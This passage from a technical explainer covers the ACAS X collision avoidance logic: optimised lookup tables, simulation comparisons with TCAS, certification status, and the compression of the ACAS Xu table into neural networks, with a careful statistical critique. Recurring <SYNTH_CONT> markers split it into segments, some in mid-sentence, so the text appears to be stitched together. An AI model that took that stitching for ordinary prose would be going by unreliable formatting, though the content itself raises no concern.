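| Intruder's vertical rate | The same | 21 |
| Time to horizontal closest approach | 0 to 40 s, in steps of 1 | 41 |
| Advisory state | Current advisory, and seconds until the pilot responds | 23 |

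Multiplying the counts gives about 8.7 million states. The table must include the advisory state because a climb advisory means something different to a pilot already descending on an earlier advisory.

The actions are the advisories. The first advisory can be to climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute, and the model pilot starts to follow it after five seconds. The system can then strengthen the advisory to 2,500 ft per minute, reverse it or end it. The pilot reacts to a strengthened or reversed advisory after three seconds.

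Each second, the model gives an aircraft that is not following an advisory a random vertical acceleration, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². Unlike the straight-line projection in TCAS, this model allows for an intruder that suddenly starts to climb. The next state seldom falls on a grid point, so the program divides that state's probability among the surrounding points and gives the nearest ones the largest shares.

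The designers assigned a cost of 1 to an NMAC, 0.01 each to a first alert and a reversal, and 0.009 to a strengthening. They also gave a reward of 0.0001 for each second without an advisory, so that the system would end an advisory once the danger had passed. With these values, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by at least about one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit that they chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

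### Solving the problem backwards in time

Dynamic programming finds the best advisory for every state by starting at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and working backwards. Let J_k(s, a) be the expected total cost of choosing advisory a in state s with k seconds left, and then choosing the best advisory every second after that. It follows from the costs for k − 1 seconds:

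J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost, T is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum is over all next states, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′.

In a small invented example of the calculation, altitude comes in levels 200 ft apart. If the aircraft are on the same level at time zero, they have an NMAC, which carries a penalty of 1. In each step without an advisory, the ownship has a 1/2 chance of staying where it is relative to the intruder and a 1/4 chance each of moving one level up or down. A climb advisory shifts all three outcomes up by one level, and a descend advisory shifts them down by one. Every step with an advisory adds a penalty of 0.1.

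One step before time zero, with both aircraft on the same level, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5. A climb has an expected cost of 0.35, which is 0.1 plus 0.25 for the 1/4 chance of an NMAC, so the system should alert. If the ownship is one level above the intruder, the expected cost is 0.25 for doing nothing and 0.1 for a climb.

These results determine the costs two steps before time zero. If the aircraft are at the same level, doing nothing now has an expected cost of (1/2 × 0.35) + (1/4 × 0.1) + (1/4 × 0.1) = 0.225, while climbing has an expected cost of 0.1 + (1/4 × 0.35) + (1/2 × 0.1) = 0.2375. Waiting is slightly better, even though the aircraft are heading straight for each other. The table lists the best action and its expected cost for each state.

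| Ownship's position | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels above | None (0.044) | None (0.025) | None (0) |
| One level above | None (0.125) | Climb (0.125) | Climb (0.1) |
| Same level | None (0.175) | None (0.225) | Climb or descend (0.35) |
| One level below | None (0.125) | Descend (0.125) | Descend (0.1) |
| Two levels below | None (0.044) | None (0.025) | None (0) |

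The prototype's full table also delays an advisory when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time. Waiting until one of them drifts above the other is best because an early advisory might have to be reversed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that this delay surprised many engineers with long experience of TCAS, which has no such delay.

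The table also reflects the assumptions of the model used to optimise it. The prototype never issues a first alert in the last five seconds before closest approach, because the model pilot always takes five seconds to respond and an alert would add a penalty without changing the outcome. Real pilots sometimes react sooner. When the designers gave a quicker response some probability, alerts appeared in those final seconds too.

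The calculation takes less than a minute on one processor core. It uses only the costs for the following second, so it doesn't have to list the possible flight paths, whose number grows exponentially with time.

### Adding horizontal motion

The time to closest approach is easy to compute when two aircraft fly straight at each other, but not when they turn. Adding the horizontal positions and speeds to the grid would produce a table of more than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by using the fact that vertical advisories do not change the horizontal paths. They computed a second table, with 730,000 states, that gives the probability D_k that the intruder will first come within 500 ft horizontally in exactly k seconds. In flight, the system combines the two:

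J(s, a) = D₀ × J₀(s, a) + D₁ × J₁(s, a) + … + D₃₉ × J₃₉(s, a) + a term for times beyond 39 seconds

The two tables together need about 500 MB. They reduce unnecessary alerts because an intruder that will probably pass well to one side has low values of D_k throughout.

### From sensor readings to an advisory

An aircraft in flight never knows its exact state. ACAS X therefore converts its sensor readings into a set of possible states, each with a weight that gives its probability. It averages the cost of each advisory over these states and issues the one with the lowest average:

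best advisory = the a that minimises Σ b(s) × J(s, a), where b(s) is the weight of state s

The small example shows why averaging over the possible states is safer than using only the most likely one. Suppose that one step before time zero, there is a 55% chance that the ownship is two levels above the intruder and a 45% chance that it is one level above. In the more likely state, no advisory is necessary. But the average cost of doing nothing is 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125, and a climb costs 0.1 in either state, so the system should order a climb.

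The method assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next decision, so it works poorly when some actions are valuable mainly for the information they provide. This is a minor weakness in collision avoidance, because climbing or descending does little to improve an aircraft's information about the intruder.

The table stores a cost for every advisory, not just the name of the best one, because names like "climb" and "descend" can't be averaged. A compressed version of the table therefore has to reproduce the costs as well as the choices. In the ACAS Xu literature, the costs have their sign reversed and are called scores, so the highest is best.

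Some requirements are hard to fit into the optimisation, so ACAS X adds further costs in flight, after the lookup. Katz and colleagues call these online costs. For example, one discourages descend advisories near the ground, and others adapt the system to a particular type of aircraft.

Online costs also coordinate two aircraft that both carry a system. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft adds a large cost to every advisory that conflicts with the message. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos measured the effect of such a rule in 500,000 encounters with noisy sensors. When each aircraft followed its own half of a joint plan without exchanging messages, about 165 NMACs occurred per million encounters, because both systems sometimes placed their own aircraft on top and ordered the same manoeuvre. The rate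 was about 14 per million for TCAS and about 7 for an optimised logic that forced the second aircraft to choose a compatible advisory.

Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but they should turn in opposite directions when one overtakes the other. ACAS Xu uses a separate table to choose the coordination message.

### The 2011 comparison with TCAS

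Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran their logic and TCAS version 7.1 on the same million encounters, drawn from the radar-based model for aircraft under air traffic control. Only the ownship had a collision avoidance system, and its pilot always responded after the standard delay. The simulated sensor had random errors with standard deviations of 50 ft in range and 10° in bearing, and it reported the intruder's altitude in steps of 25 ft.

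The tests covered two versions of the logic. One used the table of probabilities D_k, and the other used a single estimate of the time to closest approach, much as TCAS does.

| Measure | Optimised, with D_k table | Optimised, single time estimate | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per million encounters | 70 | 34 | 143 |
| Alert rate | 20.1% | 39.2% | 50.3% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 0.08% | 0.19% | 0.33% |
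| Encounters with a strengthening | 10.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Average time with an advisory | 2.5 s | 8.1 s | 11.0 s |

Both versions had fewer NMACs than TCAS even though they issued fewer alerts. The D_k version had about half as many NMACs as TCAS and alerted in fewer than half as many encounters. If the NMAC figures were plain counts, their random errors would be about 8 for this version and 12 for TCAS, much smaller than the difference of 73 between them.

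The optimised logic did worse than TCAS on one measure, how often it strengthened its advisories. The D_k version did so about nine times as often. The logic waits longer before alerting, so it sometimes has to strengthen an advisory after issuing it. A higher penalty for strengthening would reduce this, but would lead to more alerts, more reversals or less safety.

TCAS had fewer NMACs here than the about 370 per million that Espindle and colleagues found with one equipped aircraft, because absolute rates depend on each study's simulation setup.

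### Slow pilots and noisy sensors

The pilot in those simulations always responded after a fixed delay, which is unrealistic. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer made the delay random. Each second after a first advisory, the pilot has a 1/6 chance of starting to respond, so the delay averages five seconds but is sometimes much longer. After a change of advisory, the chance is 1/4. They optimised one table for the fixed delay and others for variable delays, then tested each table and TCAS with both kinds of pilot in half a million radar-based encounters without sensor noise.

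| System | NMACs per million, fixed delay | NMACs per million, variable delay | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 58 | 140 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for a variable delay | 59 | 72 | 12.9% |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 47.5% |

The table optimised for pilots who respond after a fixed delay had 142% more NMACs when the delay varied. NMACs rose by almost the same proportion with TCAS, which also assumes a fixed delay. Optimising the table for variable delays removed most of this increase and raised the alert rate by only 1.4 percentage points. The estimates have standard errors of about 10% on average, so the difference between 58 and 59 is well within the error, but the difference between 72 and 140 is far too large to be chance.

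Even the variable pilots in the simulations never moved against an advisory, though they might ignore one for a while. Some of the real crews monitored around Boston did move against theirs.

Sensor noise did less harm in the radar-based encounters. It raised the D_k version's NMACs from 61 per million with perfect sensors to 70. The alert rate rose much more, from 11.6% to 20.1%, because the logic has to alert in more cases when the intruder's position is less certain. Bearing errors matter most for this version, which uses bearing to estimate whether the intruder will pass to one side. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the standard deviation of the bearing error up to 15° and found that the logic still had fewer NMACs and fewer alerts than TCAS in the radar-based encounters. Large bearing errors did more harm in artificial encounters that were nearly all head-on, because the logic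 sometimes misestimated the intruder's heading and failed to alert.

### Tuning the costs by simulation

The optimisation finds the best table for a given set of costs, but the designers have to choose those costs. One way is to compute a table for each of many alert costs, simulate the same encounters with each table, and plot its safety against its alert rate. The designers can then decide how much safety they require and choose the table that achieves it with the fewest alerts.

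For ACAS X itself the choice was more complicated, because pilots object to some alerts much more than to others. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that 51% of the advisories recorded in more than four years of US monitoring came from aircraft that were flying 500 ft apart vertically in visual conditions, which is legal and safe. The development team tested each version of the logic on four sources of encounters:

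- more than 100,000 radar recordings of real encounters in which TCAS had alerted
- encounters drawn from the radar-based model
- simulated procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, some with deliberate pilot or controller errors
- stress tests, built from tracks recorded before TCAS existed and altered to make them harder

After each round, experts reviewed the results, decided what to improve and adjusted the logic. By 2012 they had done this over six rounds. The risk ratio was then 0.048, compared with 0.0896 for TCAS, and the overall alert rate was 40% lower. The numbers of alerts in three common situations show where the improvement came from:

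| Situation | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Planned vertical separation of 500 ft | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Planned vertical separation of 1,000 ft | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the model behind the table did not include them. The model assumes random accelerations, so the table treats two aircraft descending side by side towards neighbouring runways as dangerous. Katz and colleagues report that the full tuning process took 15 months. Each new table needed another large set of simulations, so the team also used surrogate models, which need less computation to predict approximately how a change in the costs will affect the results.

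### Does this kind of testing flatter ACAS X?

A logic has an advantage in a test that uses the same assumptions as its optimisation. Readers can judge the size of this advantage from the 2011 report, because Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tested the D_k version on encounters in which aircraft moved with random accelerations, as the optimisation assumes.

| Encounters | Sensors | Optimised, NMACs per million | TCAS, NMACs per million |
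|---|---|---|---|
| Random accelerations | Perfect | 1 | 61 |
| Random accelerations | Noisy | 29 | 75 |
| Radar-based model | Perfect | 61 | 154 |
| Radar-based model | Noisy | 70 | 143 |

In encounters drawn from the model used to optimise it, and with perfect sensors, the optimised logic appears about 60 times safer than TCAS, although this ratio is very rough because it is based on a single NMAC. Either noisy sensors or more realistic, radar-based traffic reduces the advantage to a factor of between two and three. The two kinds of encounters used different alert costs, so they are not perfectly comparable, but the drop is too large for that to change the conclusion. Only the radar-based results are much of a guide to real flying. They are a fair test of the optimisation because it did not use the radar-based model to predict how aircraft move.

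The researchers also tested the effect of wrong assumptions about acceleration. They optimised a table for a standard deviation of 8 ft/s² and simulated encounters with values from 0 to 15 ft/s². The table led to fewer NMACs than TCAS at every value tested, though it did best when the assumption was about right. Optimising for the worst of several acceleration models made the results less sensitive still, but produced more alerts.

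The 2012 results are more open to doubt. The team measured its final improvement on the same four sources of encounters that had guided all six rounds of tuning. The tuning is unlikely to have fitted the logic to individual encounters, because the team adjusted only a modest number of cost parameters and used very large samples. It could still have fitted the logic to features that all the encounters share, such as how the simulated pilots respond. The tuning of TCAS could not have done this, because its designers used older models.

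The radar recordings are also biased because they include only encounters in which TCAS alerted. A new system could hardly alert more often than TCAS on these recordings, and they exclude any new alerts it would issue in other traffic. Simulated encounters and flights in ordinary traffic can reveal those alerts.

Even so, ACAS X is unlikely to be less safe than TCAS. Its safety advantage appeared with different traffic models, pilots and sensors, and usually came with fewer alerts. The size of that advantage is much less certain than its existence.

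### Checks beyond random encounters

Because the logic is a table, analysts can examine it in ways that would be impractical with the rules of TCAS. The same backward calculation that produces the table can also compute the probability of an NMAC from every state. This took eight seconds for all 8.7 million states of the 2011 prototype, whereas Monte Carlo simulation, at one minute per state, would take about 17 years. The probabilities show where the logic is weakest, but they are only as accurate as the motion model used to compute them.

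Adaptive stress testing uses the full simulator to look for failures. A reinforcement learning program, which improves its choices by trial and error, controls the random events in an encounter, such as sensor errors and the intruder's manoeuvres. It earns a reward for causing an NMAC and a penalty for each improbable event, so over many attempts it finds the most likely ways for the system to fail. Katz and colleagues note that collision avoidance was one of the method's first applications, and researchers have since used it on driving systems and language models. It gives engineers specific failures to study and fix, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen and can't prove that no others exist.

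With formal methods, an analyst states assumptions about how aircraft and pilots may behave, then either proves that no behaviour within those assumptions leads to a collision or finds one that does. Researchers have applied several of these methods to TCAS and ACAS X, including models that combine continuous flight with discrete advisories, and games in which the intruder may make the worst possible move. A proof covers every case that satisfies the assumptions, however rare, but none outside them.

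Flight tests show whether the simulators resemble reality. For the first test of ACAS X, planned for 2013, engineers put the new logic into an existing TCAS unit and kept its surveillance system, so that any difference in performance would come from the logic alone. NASA's Ikhana, a large research drone, carried ACAS Xu in a successful flight test in 2014. Later, airline-style crews flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. That trial revealed two problems that years of simulation had not, and engineers changed the logic for traffic alerts, which warn pilots about a nearby aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre, and the software that tracks other aircraft.

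### From test results to accepted standards

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the technical standards for collision avoidance systems. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions of pilots and controllers. During development, the ACAS X team regularly presented its simulated safety and alert results to these committees, and other organisations did their own evaluations. Once the members agreed, RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard that specifies the logic. The TCAS standard contains pseudocode that each manufacturer must turn into a program. For ACAS X, manufacturers receive code in the Julia programming language and the finished tables, which makes mistakes less likely.

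A national regulator then tells manufacturers how to build equipment to the standard and approves the equipment's installation on each type of aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets matching rules worldwide and accepts the risk ratio as a safety measure.

The versions of ACAS X have reached different stages:

- **ACAS Xa**, for airliners, has completed the process. Its standard is RTCA DO-385A, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued the order that allows manufacturers to build it. The same order covers ACAS Xo, a companion mode for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, where the general table alerts too often.
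- **ACAS Xu**, for larger drones, has had a standard since 2020, RTCA DO-386.
- **ACAS sXu**, for small drones, has had one since 2022, RTCA DO-396.
- **ACAS Xr**, for helicopters, was still in development when Katz and colleagues described the programme in October 2025.

Regulations still required TCAS at that time, and Katz and colleagues expect both TCAS and ACAS X to be in use for many years. They also expect regulators to need new procedures for systems that use neural networks. Accepting a table of optimised numbers in place of written rules was already a large step, and accepting a network in place of the table would be another.

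### The ACAS Xu horizontal table

For ACAS Xa, the tables fit into the available memory. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu is much larger, because it takes more numbers to describe how two aircraft move in a plane than how they move up and down. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe its layout in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Each state has seven variables:

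| Symbol | Variable |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from the ownship to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's heading |
| v_own | Ownship's speed |
| v_int | Intruder's speed |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

Here the advisories control the horizontal motion, and a single number, τ, summarises the vertical motion. In the vertical logic, τ has the opposite role.

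The five possible advisories are Clear of Conflict, weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3° per second). A drone that holds a strong turn for 30 seconds changes its heading by 90°.

The grid has 120 million states with five scores each, so the table contains 600 million numbers and takes up about 2.4 GB at four bytes per number. The optimisation first produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which the designers shrink by a factor of 180 by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly. When Julian and colleagues compare a neural network with "the original table", they mean this reduced one. Between the reduced table's grid points, the system uses the scores of the nearest point, so its advisories can change abruptly where those from the full table would change gradually.

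Modern computers can easily hold the 2.4 GB table, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted ACAS Xu to run on hardware that was already certified. Such hardware has no formal memory limit, but Julian and colleagues took 120 MB, one twentieth of the table's size, as a safe target.

Simpler methods could not shrink the horizontal table enough without making the advisories worse. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four causes no noticeable loss of performance, but it only halves the table. Another method stores blocks of identical scores only once, which had been enough for an early version of ACAS Xa. A third uses the symmetry between left and right turns.

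## The first neural network in place of the ACAS Xu table, 2016 to 2018

The horizontal table of ACAS Xu had to shrink by a factor of twenty to reach the 120 MB target. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two methods in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. One removes repetition from the table, and the other trains a neural network to calculate the scores. Julian and colleagues developed the network further in a 2018 preprint, and the journal version appeared in March 2019.

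### Why simpler compression failed

The 2016 team called its first method origami compression because it folds the table along its symmetries. The method splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories. In each of these, it finds the lowest score across all values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It subtracts these lowest scores and stores them separately as offsets. Many of the 25 tables are then similar, especially once left and right are swapped, so the method keeps one copy for each group of similar tables. A tolerance sets how similar tables must be to share a copy.

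| Copies kept | Size | States with a different best advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| 8 | 492.6 MB | 0.36% |
| 7 | 446.9 MB | 5.98% |
| 1 | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |

Even the smallest version is too large. Removing each copy saves about 46 MB, but about 127 MB of offsets and other data would remain however many copies were removed, so merging more tables could not have met the target.

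For the 2018 preprint, Julian and colleagues considered several standard methods from statistics and machine learning. Linear regression multiplies each state variable by a fixed weight and adds the products. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it did hardly better than predicting the average score everywhere. A weighted sum cannot represent how the danger from an intruder depends on combinations of variables, such as a short distance together with a converging heading.

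The researchers ruled out support vector machines because their computing time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, and the table has 120 million states. Image compression such as JPEG 2000 would shrink the file, but the aircraft's computer would have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it.

Decision trees were the best alternative. A tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the intruder is closer than a certain distance, and each end point stores the average scores of the states that reach it. Trees of up to 100 MB had a typical score error above 3.0 and picked a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. Julian and colleagues judged that this could significantly change the system's performance, though they reported no simulated encounters for the trees.

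### A network with 600,000 parameters

The network takes the seven state variables as inputs and gives five outputs, one score for each advisory. It has six hidden layers of units in between. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The early layers have more units than the later ones. The researchers tried three to seven hidden layers and found little improvement beyond six.

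The network has about 600,000 parameters, which are its weights and constants. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 MB, one thousandth of the table's size. There is only one parameter for every 200 states, so the network cannot store each table entry separately and has to approximate the table using regularities in it.

Training started from random parameters. For each batch of 65,536 states, the program measured how far the network's scores were from the table's and adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It went through the whole table 1,200 times, which took four days on a computer with four graphics processors.

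### The asymmetric loss

The loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The usual choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted score and the table's score. It leads to accurate scores but doesn't measure whether they are in the right order. In many states the best two scores are almost equal, so a small error can swap them.

In an invented example, the table gives weak left a score of 10.0 and strong left 9.8. Two networks predict the other three scores perfectly but make errors in these two:

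| | Weak left | Strong left | Chosen advisory | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10.0 | 9.8 | Weak left | | |
| Network A | 9.85 | 9.95 | Strong left | 0.045 | 0.56 |
| Network B | 10.3 | 9.5 | Weak left | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Network A has a quarter of the squared error of network B but outputs the wrong turn advisory. Training with squared error would still favour network A.

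Julian and colleagues changed the loss so that errors in the harmful direction cost more. For each advisory, the loss is

loss = c × (predicted score − table score)²

The factor c is large when the network underestimates the best advisory or overestimates any other, and 1 otherwise. Each state has one best advisory and four others, so the researchers made the factor for the best advisory four times as large. The last column of the table assumes factors of 20 and 5. Network A makes both kinds of harmful error, so its loss is 20 × 0.15² + 5 × 0.15² = 0.56. Network B's errors are both in the harmless direction, so its loss stays at 0.18, and training would now favour network B.

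Julian and colleagues rejected a loss that rewards only the right choice of advisory, as in image classification, because ACAS Xu also needs accurate scores.

### How closely the network matched the table

The network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories when trained with the asymmetric loss, but only 72–74% when trained with ordinary squared error. Over all states, including those in which the table gives Clear of Conflict, the policy error was 2.02%, or about 2.4 million states. The typical score error was 0.923, compared with 17.9 for linear regression.

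The network's overall error rate is lower than its error rates for turns because Clear of Conflict fills most of the table and is easier to learn. If the network misses at least 6% of the turn advisories but only 2.02% of all advisories, turns can make up at most about a third of the states.

In 2016, Julian and colleagues reported a policy error of 2.07% and also checked the order of the other advisories. The network's ranking of the five advisories differed from the table's in 37.94% of states, and its top two differed in 23.83%. For the most accurate origami version, the corresponding figures were 18.35% and 7.33%. These differences can matter in flight, because an advisory that is second best in each of several possible states may have the best average across them. A network that agrees with the table in 98% of grid states may therefore agree less often when the sensors are noisy.

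Even with this loss function, a small network may not match the table closely. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues used the same kind of loss to train 50 networks on a prototype table for ACAS sXu. The networks took up 792 kB altogether and chose the table's advisory in 94.4% of states, a policy error of 5.6%.

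### The test on 1.5 million encounters

To find out whether these differences affected safety, the 2016 team put the network into a closed-loop simulator and flew about 1.5 million encounters from an airspace encounter model, with sensor noise. They did the same with the original table and the four origami versions:

| Version | P(NMAC) | P(Alert) | P(Reversal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.0001546 | 0.55485 | 0.007438 |
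| Origami, 15 copies | 0.0001545 | 0.55499 | 0.007447 |
| Origami, 8 copies | 0.0001545 | 0.55553 | 0.007729 |
| Origami, 7 copies | 0.0001296 | 0.65317 | 0.006794 |
| Origami, 1 copy | 0.0001554 | 0.62617 | 0.011789 |
| Neural network | 0.0001272 | 0.53128 | 0.006903 |

The network did better on all three measures than the table it was copying, with 18% fewer NMACs, 4% fewer alerts and 7% fewer reversals. It also had fewer NMACs than any origami version, including those that matched the table's advisories more closely.

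The 2018 preprint gives the same probabilities for the table and the network as the earlier paper, to the last digit. A new simulation would be very unlikely to reproduce them exactly, so the two papers almost certainly report the same experiment.

If the encounters were independent and counted equally, the probabilities would correspond to about 232 NMACs for the table and 191 for the network. The difference of 41 is about two standard errors, where one standard error is √(232 + 191), or about 21. This is just enough to be significant by the usual convention. The network's reduction in NMACs could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to almost zero. On the same assumptions, the network alerted in about 35,000 fewer encounters and reversed an advisory in about 800 fewer, and both differences are much too large to be due to chance.

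No row gives the NMAC probability without a collision avoidance system, so readers cannot calculate a risk ratio for either the table or the network. Borrowing a baseline from another study would be misleading. For example, Espindle and colleagues used a different set of encounters and found 0.0030 NMACs per encounter without TCAS, which would give risk ratios of about 5% for the table and 4% for the network. The baseline cancels when the two systems are compared, so the network's risk ratio in this test is 82% of the table's whatever the baseline is.

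The missing row also makes it impossible to separate unresolved NMACs from induced ones. Bak and Tran (2022) note in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that, because the simulated sensors were noisy, readers cannot tell from the results whether the remaining NMACs came from the noise or from the advisories.

### Weighted encounters and shared encounters

The calculation of two standard errors wrongly assumes that every encounter counts equally. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2016 that each encounter is weighted by its relative probability. They did not repeat this in 2018, but the results confirm it. In an unweighted count of 1.5 million encounters, one extra NMAC would raise P(NMAC) by 0.00000067. The P(NMAC) values for the original table and the 15-copy origami version differ by less than a third of that, which is possible only if some encounters count for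 much less than one.

The effect on the error depends on the weights of the encounters that ended in NMACs. If the average weight over all encounters were 1 and each NMAC had a weight of 0.05, the published probabilities would come from about 4,600 NMACs for the table and 3,800 for the network, a difference of nearly nine standard errors. If each NMAC had a weight of 10, they would come from only 23 and 19, and the difference could easily be chance. This second case can arise with ACAS Xu because it orders turns. Neither paper reports the sum of the squared weights, which readers would need to calculate the error.

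The two systems probably flew the same encounters, which makes the comparison more precise. The 2016 paper refers to a single encounter set and plots one encounter as flown by both systems, but it does not specify whether both received the same sensor errors. The results suggest that they did. The original table and the two most accurate origami versions have almost the same policy, and their NMAC probabilities agree to within about 0.1%. Separate encounters or sensor errors would probably have produced larger differences by chance.

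If the table alone had failed in 70 of the shared encounters and the network alone in 29, the gap of 41 would be about four standard errors, assuming equal weights. The network's lower NMAC rate is therefore probably a real difference on this set of encounters, but the papers do not give the actual counts, and the published figures are not enough to establish it.

The network's lower alert rate is also uncertain, because the encounter set concentrates on near misses. Julian and colleagues warned in 2016 that alerting earlier often causes more unnecessary alerts, and that further analysis was needed to determine whether the network would still alert less often in a broader set of encounters. Simulating more encounters from the same set would not answer that question.

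### Does a smoother function explain the improvement?

The network outperformed the table it copied. Julian and colleagues pointed to the table's nearest-point lookup, which makes its advisories change in steps, whereas the network accepts any input values and its scores change gradually. In 2016 they wrote that this difference "may explain" the better results, and by 2018 they presented it as the reason.

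A simplified example shows how the effect could work. Suppose the table has grid points at distances of 10,000 and 12,000 ft. A turn scores 3 points more than Clear of Conflict at 10,000 ft and 1 point less at 12,000 ft. With nearest-point lookup, the alert begins at 11,000 ft, halfway between them. If the scores changed in a straight line between the two points, the alert would begin at 11,500 ft, which is one second earlier for aircraft closing at 500 ft per second. If the turn instead scored 1 point more at 10,000 ft and 3 points less at 12,000 ft, the alert would come one second later than with nearest-point lookup. Smoothing can therefore add time in dangerous encounters and remove alerts in others, which fits the pattern in the results.

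The papers' main evidence is a few individual encounters. In the encounter plotted in 2016, both systems order a left turn, but the network does so sooner. The aircraft that follows the table then reverses its turn to try to pass behind the intruder, too late to avoid an NMAC. The aircraft that follows the network passes in front. The 2018 preprint shows two more encounters, with later networks. In one, the network alerts seven seconds before the table, and in the other it orders a turn in the opposite direction. These examples show that the network can do better than the table, but not how often smoothing is the cause. The papers show no encounters in which the network failed and the table succeeded, although there were probably some.

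The network also differs from the table at the grid points, where the table needs no interpolation. Its best advisory differs from the table's in 2% of those states, and its best two differ in almost a quarter. The asymmetric loss also tends to make the network overstate the best advisory's lead over the others. Any of these differences could change the outcome of an encounter.

The origami results show that errors in a compressed table can reduce NMACs without smoothing. The version with seven copies still used nearest-point lookup and gave a different advisory from the original table in 5.98% of states, yet it had 16% fewer NMACs, almost as large an improvement as the network's. It also alerted more often, in 65% of encounters instead of 55%. More alerts cannot explain the network's improvement, since it alerted less often than the table, but its errors could have made some alerts earlier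 and removed others.

The table's advisories also change less abruptly in flight than they would if ACAS Xu looked up a single state. It averages the scores over several possible states, which often have different nearest grid points. As the aircraft move, those nearest grid points change at different times, so the averaged scores change in smaller steps. The network therefore has less to smooth, especially when the sensors are noisy.

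Rounding the network's inputs to the nearest grid point before each calculation, then rerunning the same encounters, could distinguish between the explanations. The network would keep its errors at the grid points but lose its smoothness between them. If P(NMAC) rose back to about 0.000155, smoothing would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 0.000127, the changed scores would have to be the cause.

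Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed this same rounding for a different purpose. It leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. They did not simulate any encounters, but argued that the rounded network would perform acceptably because the table, which also uses the nearest point, had done so in the simulations by Julian and colleagues. They overlooked that the network's scores at the grid points differ from the table's. They had to train their own networks on tables from a simpler public system, because the original authors told them that regulations prevented the release of the training data and source code.

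Two other experiments, both with the table, would test this explanation. The simulator could use the full table of hundreds of gigabytes, whose grid points are closer together, or interpolate between the points of the reduced table. If smoothing is the cause, both should produce results close to the network's. Interpolating in the six numerical variables would take longer, because each lookup would require up to 64 grid points instead of one. Neither paper reports such a test. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACAS Xu still uses the nearest grid point.

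Smoothing could plausibly explain at least part of the improvement, but the published results are not enough to separate its effect from that of the network's errors. If the errors were responsible, the improvement would be partly luck, and another network trained on the same table might do worse than the table.

### Fifty times slower

The network needed far more computing time than the table. Reading a score from a table takes a few steps, while the network performs about 600,000 multiplications for each state. In 2016, Julian and colleagues measured 0.32 milliseconds per calculation, about 100 times as long as a table lookup. An optimised software library reduced this to 0.077 milliseconds. In 2018 they reported that each calculation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer and that producing each advisory took 50 times as long in total as with the table.

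Each advisory takes many calculations, so even 0.6 milliseconds per calculation can add up to a substantial part of the one second between advisories. The system evaluates several possible states for each intruder, looks ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last, and must handle up to 30 intruders at once. The most demanding cases take hundreds of calculations, and 500 of them take 0.3 seconds on a modern computer. The certified computers that the network was meant for are slower and must also do other work.

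The network had solved the storage problem but could not yet replace the table in flight. The table itself often ended alerts too early, producing many split advisories, which the first test had not measured. Julian and colleagues changed the table's scores to reduce them, so their next networks copied a different table.

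## Forty-five small networks and ten million encounters

The single network took fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory, because every calculation used all of its roughly 600,000 parameters. Julian and colleagues therefore looked for ways to use fewer parameters at a time. They first tried removing connections from the network, then replaced it with 45 small networks, only one of which runs for any given state. This solved the speed problem, but the first set was less safe than the table, and they had to change the training twice to bring the number of NMACs back down.

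### Why pruning was not enough

Pruning removes connections between a network's units, and each connection removed saves one multiplication every time the network runs. In image recognition, other researchers had removed 90% of a network's connections without making it perform worse.

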